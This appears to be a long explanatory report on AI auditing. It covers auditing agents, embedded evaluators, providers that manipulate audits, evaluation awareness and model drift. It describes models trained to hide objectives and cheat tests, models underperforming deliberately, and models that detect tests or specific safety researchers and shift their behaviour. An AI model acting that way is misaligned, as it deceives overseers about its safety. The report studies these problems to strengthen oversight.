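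The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In its basic configuration, it could only chat with the target and set the target's general instructions. Twelve other configurations each added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

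With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- With **text completion**, which reached 58.0%, the target receives raw text outside any chat format and continues it.
- With **user persona sampling**, at 53.2%, the target writes the next message from the user instead of its own reply.
- With **prefilling**, at 51.6%, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target has to go on from there.

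These figures are for "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat.

The averages hide large differences between classes of model. The table compares plain chat with the average of the five white-box configurations (two kinds of steering vector and the three other interpretability tools), and includes the best black-box result where it is informative.

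| How the researchers trained the target | White-box tools against plain chat | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, lighter secrecy training | 46.9% against 40.2% | Scaffolded text completion: 86.6% |
| Documents, heavier secrecy training | 3.5 points worse | Scaffolded text completion: 82.6% |
| Conversations, lighter secrecy training | About equal, near 34% | Modest gains |
| Conversations, heavier secrecy training | 3.8 points worse | No tool more than 2.1 points better than plain chat |

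White-box tools helped only on the class of model that was easiest to audit. On the hardest class, nine of the twelve tools scored below plain chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any class. Steering towards honesty made results worse, with 22.3% success overall. Text completion scored very high partly because of how the researchers built the targets. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce such documents when it continues raw text.

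Results for white-box tools were more encouraging in individual cases. One target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user discussed specific legislation. In the easiest class, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, where it saw labels about regulation and governance and then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with the two best black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User persona sampling revealed that favouritism because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

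### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced accurate clues in separate tests, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent often made poor use of its tools. It never called the unscaffolded text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

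Tools could also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, targets reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. Petri, a program that runs a large set of ready-made test conversations, had a similar effect. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They were better at spotting a model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60).

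Finally, an auditing agent may find a relevant clue but fail to form the right hypothesis from it. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned relevant labels about the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Developers of auditing tools therefore have to test both whether a tool provides relevant information and whether audits that use it succeed. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might make better use of the same clues.

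### How far the results carry over

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know the right answer in advance, which no auditor of a real product does. They can therefore measure how well a tool works, discover that a promising one fails, and repeat the test after improving it. For auditors, the most useful finding is probably that results change with the training method, since nobody knows which of the four classes most resembles a future frontier model.

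The absolute success rates are much less informative about real audits. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that may be easier to find than those of a fault that developed gradually throughout training. All the main results come from one model, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The 16 runs on each target all test the same fault, so even thousands of runs cover only 14 behaviours. The agent knew that each target had something to find and could make ten guesses. A real auditor may face a model with no hidden fault, and the success rate does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

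The experiment also does not settle the dispute over access. Its "black-box" tools require control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. An ordinary chat API usually adds those markers itself, so an outside auditor may need the provider's help to use these tools. The only white-box tools tested were interpretability tools. The agent could not fine-tune the target, run gradient attacks on it or read its training data, and Casper and colleagues' argument also depends on those kinds of access.

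Earlier audit games used human auditors. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training, and to hide that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams discovered the objective. Other researchers later replaced the teams with agents, because people cannot play again once they know the answer. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Fuller access therefore seems to matter more for some kinds of concealment than for others.

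Laboratories already use interpretability on their own frontier models and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview took a situation for a test. These signs appeared in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and in its activations but not its text at a rate of 6.5%. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

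Here white-box access revealed something that the text did not, though there was no planted answer to check the finding against. Outsiders would have needed access to the activations to run the experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and so has an interest in the matter, wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. That would include activations, fine-tuning, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

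### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. One example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose so early in development that tests of the final version could not have caught it.

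On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". That month six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

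OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing actual terms. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the assignments:

| Organisation | Assignment | Access announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), relevant training data, monitoring systems, staff |
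| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints and records from one large training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internals of models |

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to a product team's evaluation than to an audit. The other three are to publish reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its pilot. Its staff have six weeks and take no payment from OpenAI, which pays for the computing. Transluce says they do not have "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may examine at least one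 model that only OpenAI uses, but may not publish results about it. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. An unredacted version of its report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI and Apollo Research disagree about the scope of Apollo's audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI and examine training, testing, internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its safeguards. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the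 initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued.

Both statements may be accurate. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" data for a first stage, and Chen was talking about initial access, so a narrow start would not by itself break the published terms. But access to one part of one model's training could not support a conclusion about all four subjects. For instance, an auditor needs records of internal use to say whether models have attempted subversion during that use. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, judged the access insufficient for the claims that Apollo Research was meant to assess.

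Giving auditors more documents might not help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can tell an auditor which documents matter or mention a problem that nobody wrote down.

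The OpenAI pilot restricts evaluators' contact with employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

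Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise staff who have become almost friends. The Illinois law's ban on financial interests does not address this problem, which financial auditors also face.

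## Audits that the provider or the model can recognise

A query audit is evidence about the deployed system only if the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary users. A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them differently, and recognising them is often easy. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that current practice requires auditors to notify a company before they audit it. A language model may also detect signs of a test in the queries and behave differently, even if the provider does nothing.

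*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real case of a provider recognising an audit, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored which keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. The regulators' search results then looked cleaner, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

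### How few answers a provider has to alter

Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who fails any provider whose demographic parity gap on the audit set exceeds a fixed tolerance. Changing one decision in a group of 200 people moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point. To pass, a dishonest provider therefore has to change at least this many answers:

(true gap − tolerated gap) × number of people in the smaller group

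If the audit set contains 400 people, split evenly into two groups, the provider can hide an excess of 0.01 by altering 200 × 0.01 = 2 answers. That excess is far below the audit's sampling error, so chance alone could also decide whether the provider passes. Hiding an excess of 0.10 still takes only 20 altered answers, or four if the smaller group has 40 members.

The auditor can mix in control queries, whose correct answers they already know, and look for mismatches. If the provider alters m of the n answers, each control query has a chance of m/n of being among them. The provider may recognise some control queries and leave them alone, so the formula includes q, the probability that a control query passes as an ordinary one. With k control queries:

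chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If a provider alters two of 400 answers and recognises none of the auditor's 20 control queries, the chance that at least one control query detects an altered answer is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the provider alters 20 answers, the chance is 64%, which falls to 40% if it recognises half the control queries.

The auditor can get the known answers by sending the same queries from an ordinary customer's account, or by paying people to label them. A mismatch with a human label is weaker evidence, because the model may have made a mistake. With a language model, a mismatch may also come from randomness in its answers.

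### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues' remedy is an oblivious audit, in which the provider answers far more queries than the auditor uses and never learns which ones count. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a table without revealing which entry. In simplified form, the audit works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for changes.
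2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which reveals none of the answers but would expose a later change to the table.
3. The auditor picks the audit set at random from the candidates and includes some control queries.
4. To read one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen candidate and a 0 for every other candidate. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer, adds up the results and returns the sum. Every answer except the chosen one has been multiplied by zero. The provider can do this arithmetic without decrypting the list, so it doesn't know which answer it has sent.
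5. The auditor decrypts the answers and calculates the gap.

The provider now has to fix its answers before it knows which of them matter. To be confident of passing, it must also allow for the possibility that the random audit set happens to show a larger gap than the full candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of changes is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ, provided that the tolerance is larger than the margin:

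(true gap − tolerated gap + margin) × number of people in the candidate set's smaller group

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) / number of people in the audit set's smaller group)

This number is sufficient, but the proof does not show that it is necessary. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing would not need the margin. In a balanced candidate set of 2,000, it could hide an excess of 0.01 by altering about ten answers. That is the same proportion as two out of 400, so control queries would catch this provider no more often than before. The oblivious audit therefore works best against a provider that needs to be nearly certain of passing.

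The researchers calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming a provider that needed to hide half its gap. The table shows four of these combinations, with 50 control queries and q = 0.8.

| Dataset and groups compared | Smaller group's share of candidates | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 68% | 90% |
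| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubled with fewer control queries, largely because of the set-up. In all seven cases the margin exceeded the tolerance, so the researchers assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap from the candidate set. This requires altering twice the proportion of answers that removing half the gap does. Detection stayed close to zero in the hate-speech case because the gap was under one point and one group was very small.

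Retrieval itself takes little time. After the initial set-up, reading one answer from a 128 KiB table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. Reading one from an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds. For a large language model, running the model on every candidate would probably take more computation than retrieval.

The provider still knows the candidate set and can alter its answers for every candidate in it. Only the control queries connect those answers to what customers receive. If the candidates don't resemble the provider's real customers, passing the audit means little. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the provider runs its model on encrypted queries that it cannot read. This usually requires changes to the model and a lot of computation.

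Auditors can also try to make their queries indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, each query the model with their own real cases. They share only how many people were in each group and how many of them got a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions as one large audit would, and nobody has to reveal individual records. However, a participant working for the provider can invent its counts. In one simulation, two dishonest participants among 22 were enough to make a model with a gap of 23 points look fair.

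In this defence, participants report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each. An honest participant draws every round from the same pool of cases, so its figures stay fairly consistent, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's. Participants give less weight to anyone whose reports don't fit their earlier ones. No model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of participants were dishonest. Models close to the tolerance were harder to judge. The method assumes that dishonest participants do not coordinate and that the provider cannot pick out the audit queries.

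### Checking answers against what the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a check that needs no second route to the model. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay, and expects a model that hasn't been manipulated to predict them reasonably well. A provider that alters answers to close a gap will often replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the auditor has 500 such cases and accepts any model that gets at least 80% right. The provider's model gets 85%, but closing the gap means reversing 40 correct answers. Accuracy drops to 77%, and the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

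The auditor must keep the known outcomes secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair. The proof assumes that such a set exists, but if none did, the auditor could conclude that the provider was unfair without sending any queries. Public datasets are therefore a poor basis for this check.

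Even a secret dataset cannot expose every manipulation. The chance of detection depends on how far the known outcomes are from demographic parity, compared with the amount of error the auditor tolerates. If the outcomes already satisfy parity, a provider can move its answers towards parity without looking less accurate, and the theoretical chance of detection is zero. The chance approaches certainty as the distance from parity approaches the tolerated error. An auditor who tolerates less error catches more manipulation but may also accuse an honest provider whose model is merely mediocre. The theory rules out such false accusations by assuming that every honest model falls within the tolerance. It also treats the known outcomes as correct, which is a strong assumption for records of past lending or policing.

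### Replacing the model after an honest audit

A provider can also answer every query honestly and change the model afterwards. Take the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people with 500 approvals each. If an auditor checks 200 people, then by Verma and colleagues' finite-budget bound the provider can still add at least (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 80 percentage points, to the gap.

To hold the provider to this minimum, the auditor must use every query on decisions that the provider would like to reverse, which gives a distorted picture of the current model. Verma and colleagues therefore also calculate the bound for an auditor who checks equal numbers from each group and wants the measured gap to be close to the true one. Estimating the current gap more accurately gives the auditor less protection against a later increase. With a permitted error of 5 points, only 105 of the 200 checks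 in the example can fall on decisions the provider would like to reverse, and the minimum it can add rises from 80 to 89.5 percentage points.

These bounds assume that the provider can choose any pattern of decisions. When the researchers restricted it to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, about 50 queries left it very little room, even if the auditor chose them at random. An auditor cannot rely on that restriction, because a provider can override individual answers without retraining its model. The bounds also cover only a single audit. Repeated audits would leave the provider less room, as would a commitment, a cryptographic value that binds the provider to the model it showed the auditor.

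### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or by examining its activations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's AUC is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

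In each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. These models are now several releases old, so current ones may do better. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

These results depend on the choice of transcripts and questions. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote each transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Questions that work well for one model can also work badly for another.

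Asking may also suggest to the model that it is being tested. If this raises the scores of all transcripts equally, the AUC stays the same, but nobody has shown that the increase is equal. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test. The count can even fall while recognition, measured by asking the model afterwards, rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but the rate at which the models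 mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that monitored only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes this kind of monitoring, acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

A model's activations can differ between tests and real use even when its text shows no sign of this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in the same way as a steering vector. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along this direction. At each model's best layer, this score separated questions in an honesty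 test from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty test contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The score was also only weakly correlated (below 0.19) with whether a prompt led the model to remark on being tested.

The separation does not prove that the models recognised a test, because test questions and real conversations also differ in style and subject. To check such tools, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. When told that it belonged to a fictional model family with this habit, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions,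 and to 14.8% of its answers in real conversations.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten directions of the kind Heidari and colleagues studied, 22 measures that translate activations into words, and activation oracles, but none did so reliably. The test may be slightly unfair to these tools, because the researchers built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, and because the sign may partly mark exam-like questions. But the task was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the retrained model relied on conspicuous clues. Auditors therefore have no dependable way to tell whether a model silently recognised a test in a particular conversation.

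### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual does not mislead the auditor. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that this is common. In a 2025 study, only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between two settings. A 2026 study found that remarks about being tested had little effect on what models did.

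Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests of OpenAI's agents with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands what a test is for may therefore fail it for reasons that do not apply in real use.

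Anthropic's newest models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task. It is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it is a test.

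*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judging model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had taken the situation for a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is. The percentages also depend on internal readings of single conversations, and Donnelly and colleagues found such readings unreliable in their own experiment.

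### Models that respond to who is asking

An auditor's identity can also affect a model's answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model a logged-in user's email address. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with Transluce, published a study of what models do with such information. They call the ability to infer and use it "user awareness".

One study tested Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. Each identity appeared in an email address, a folder name and a short note about the user's work. Claude then did four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter: predicting its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline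 harmful requests. The questions were the same for every identity.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures rather than the general public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 percentage points on borderline requests. Outright refusals hardly changed.

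The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, almost eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. The share of trials in which Claude reasoned rose by 25 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. The researchers who ran the tests stress that these results are not evidence about the people named and are probably an accident of training.

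The researchers repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families, and confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in under 3% of cases, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

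Most audits could not distinguish a shift of 1.4 points from sampling error. The concentration among safety researchers is more troubling, because many auditors of frontier models come from that field. Tests that use invented names cannot show how a model treats particular real people. An auditor can repeat the same queries under several identities, including ordinary customers, and compare the answers. Questions with objective answers may also help. In pilot tests, such tasks showed no detectable effect, and three of four detailed marking schemes eliminated the difference in grades. The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and others, so it leaves open whether their performance on long, consequential tasks also depends on the user.

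### Sampling real use

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and have to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study of user awareness, is not convinced that human review of randomly sampled conversations is the answer. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," Steinhardt said.

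Sampling real use is the better way to measure how often a common fault occurs, because the model is responding to real users. But it is a poor way to find rare, dangerous failures, because thousands of conversations may contain none, and any the auditor finds have already reached a user. Auditors therefore still need staged tests, including ones the model might recognise.

Researchers at OpenAI have proposed a compromise that can be used before release. They take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. This tests the new model on real requests, but only on the kinds that users made of earlier models. Li and colleagues found that the earlier model's style still affected whether a conversation looked like real use, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Outside auditors also need the provider to supply the conversations, so the provider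 may learn which ones they intend to use.

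## Models that change behind an unchanged name

The theorems on manipulation concern a provider that swaps its model to deceive the auditor. Honest providers also change their models, to improve them or save money, and this can make an audit result just as outdated.

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its deployer does nothing, because the provider decides what runs behind a model's name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) uses the term version drift for cases where the name still refers to the same model but the provider serves it differently, for instance with another safety filter or other default settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind each of its model names stay fixed, but the safety classifiers, the sampling logic and the router that directs requests can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 1 July 2026,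 for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

Product drift occurs when a provider replaces or retires the model behind a name, or redirects the name to another model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, Google began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software set to use 3.7 kept working, but its answers came from 3.8. Retirement is easier to notice, because requests to a retired model usually fail. The deployer then has to choose another model, which the old audit does not cover.

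Providers intend some model names to refer to different models over time. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. A deployer who wants stability can instead request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which the provider intends to keep fixed.

### An early comparison of ChatGPT's models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's results changed sharply within three months:

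| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Gives an opinion when a survey asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that runs and passes tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Same code, after removal of any surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. It also changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey. When the same snapshot took the survey twice, only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June) of its answers changed, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

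*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argues that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The June model had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried composite numbers, the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", so they concluded that both models were guessing.

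Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March model still got 84% right overall. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range. Most of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March model could recognise many of them as composite. The June model mostly skipped the step-by-step reasoning the prompt asked for, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

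The objection is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but it does little to reassure an auditor, because customers still receive the changed behaviour. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June model capitalised the word. A hiring tool that searched for the exact lower-case answer would have stopped working. The critics agree that such changes break products built on an API.

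Later studies found changes in more serious behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The same fairness audit a year later

Facchini asked how such changes affect an audit result that someone already relies on. The study uses an invented screening tool for a venture-capital fund. The prompt gives a model the role of an experienced investor, describes a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, and includes the founder's name and university. The model decides whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

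The profiles differ only in the founder's name and university. The 36 names comprise three women's and three men's names from each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name is paired with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), which gives 216 profiles. One run submits every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

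In September 2025, Facchini ran the audit on one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name and through the same service. Facchini audited it again, together with the four providers' newer models and one from Anthropic. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches, which ranged from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

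Facchini does not claim that a preference for elite graduates is unfair. It makes a good test case because it is large and all the models show it. The study measures it with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread of the data:

d = (average amount for group A − average amount for group B) / standard deviation

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered elite graduates an average of €16,950 more than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the gap was about 0.47 standard deviations (Cohen's d), just under the 0.5 conventionally considered a medium effect. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite graduate would get more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time.

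The table shows some of the effects for GPT-4.1. The dated model name and the prompts were the same throughout. A negative figure means the model offered less.

| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
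| University in China, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in UK, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Within a year, the elite premium fell by about a fifth and the premium for French names disappeared. Over the next five weeks, none of the effects changed detectably.

### How strong the evidence of change is

Whether these shifts are statistically significant depends on what counts as one observation. If every call counts, the fall in the elite premium and the loss of the French premium are both significant. But each name appears in 150 calls, and a model may respond to "Marie Martin" differently than to other French names. For conclusions about French founders in general, an auditor has only six French names. Similarly, an auditor who rephrases 30 questions has little more than 30 observations.

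Facchini therefore also tested the changes at the level of names. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. Because the study covers nine effects, Facchini corrected for multiple tests, which meant the lowest p-value had to be below about 0.0056. The lowest, for French names, was 0.015, and the elite premium's was 0.084, so no individual change was statistically significant after the correction.

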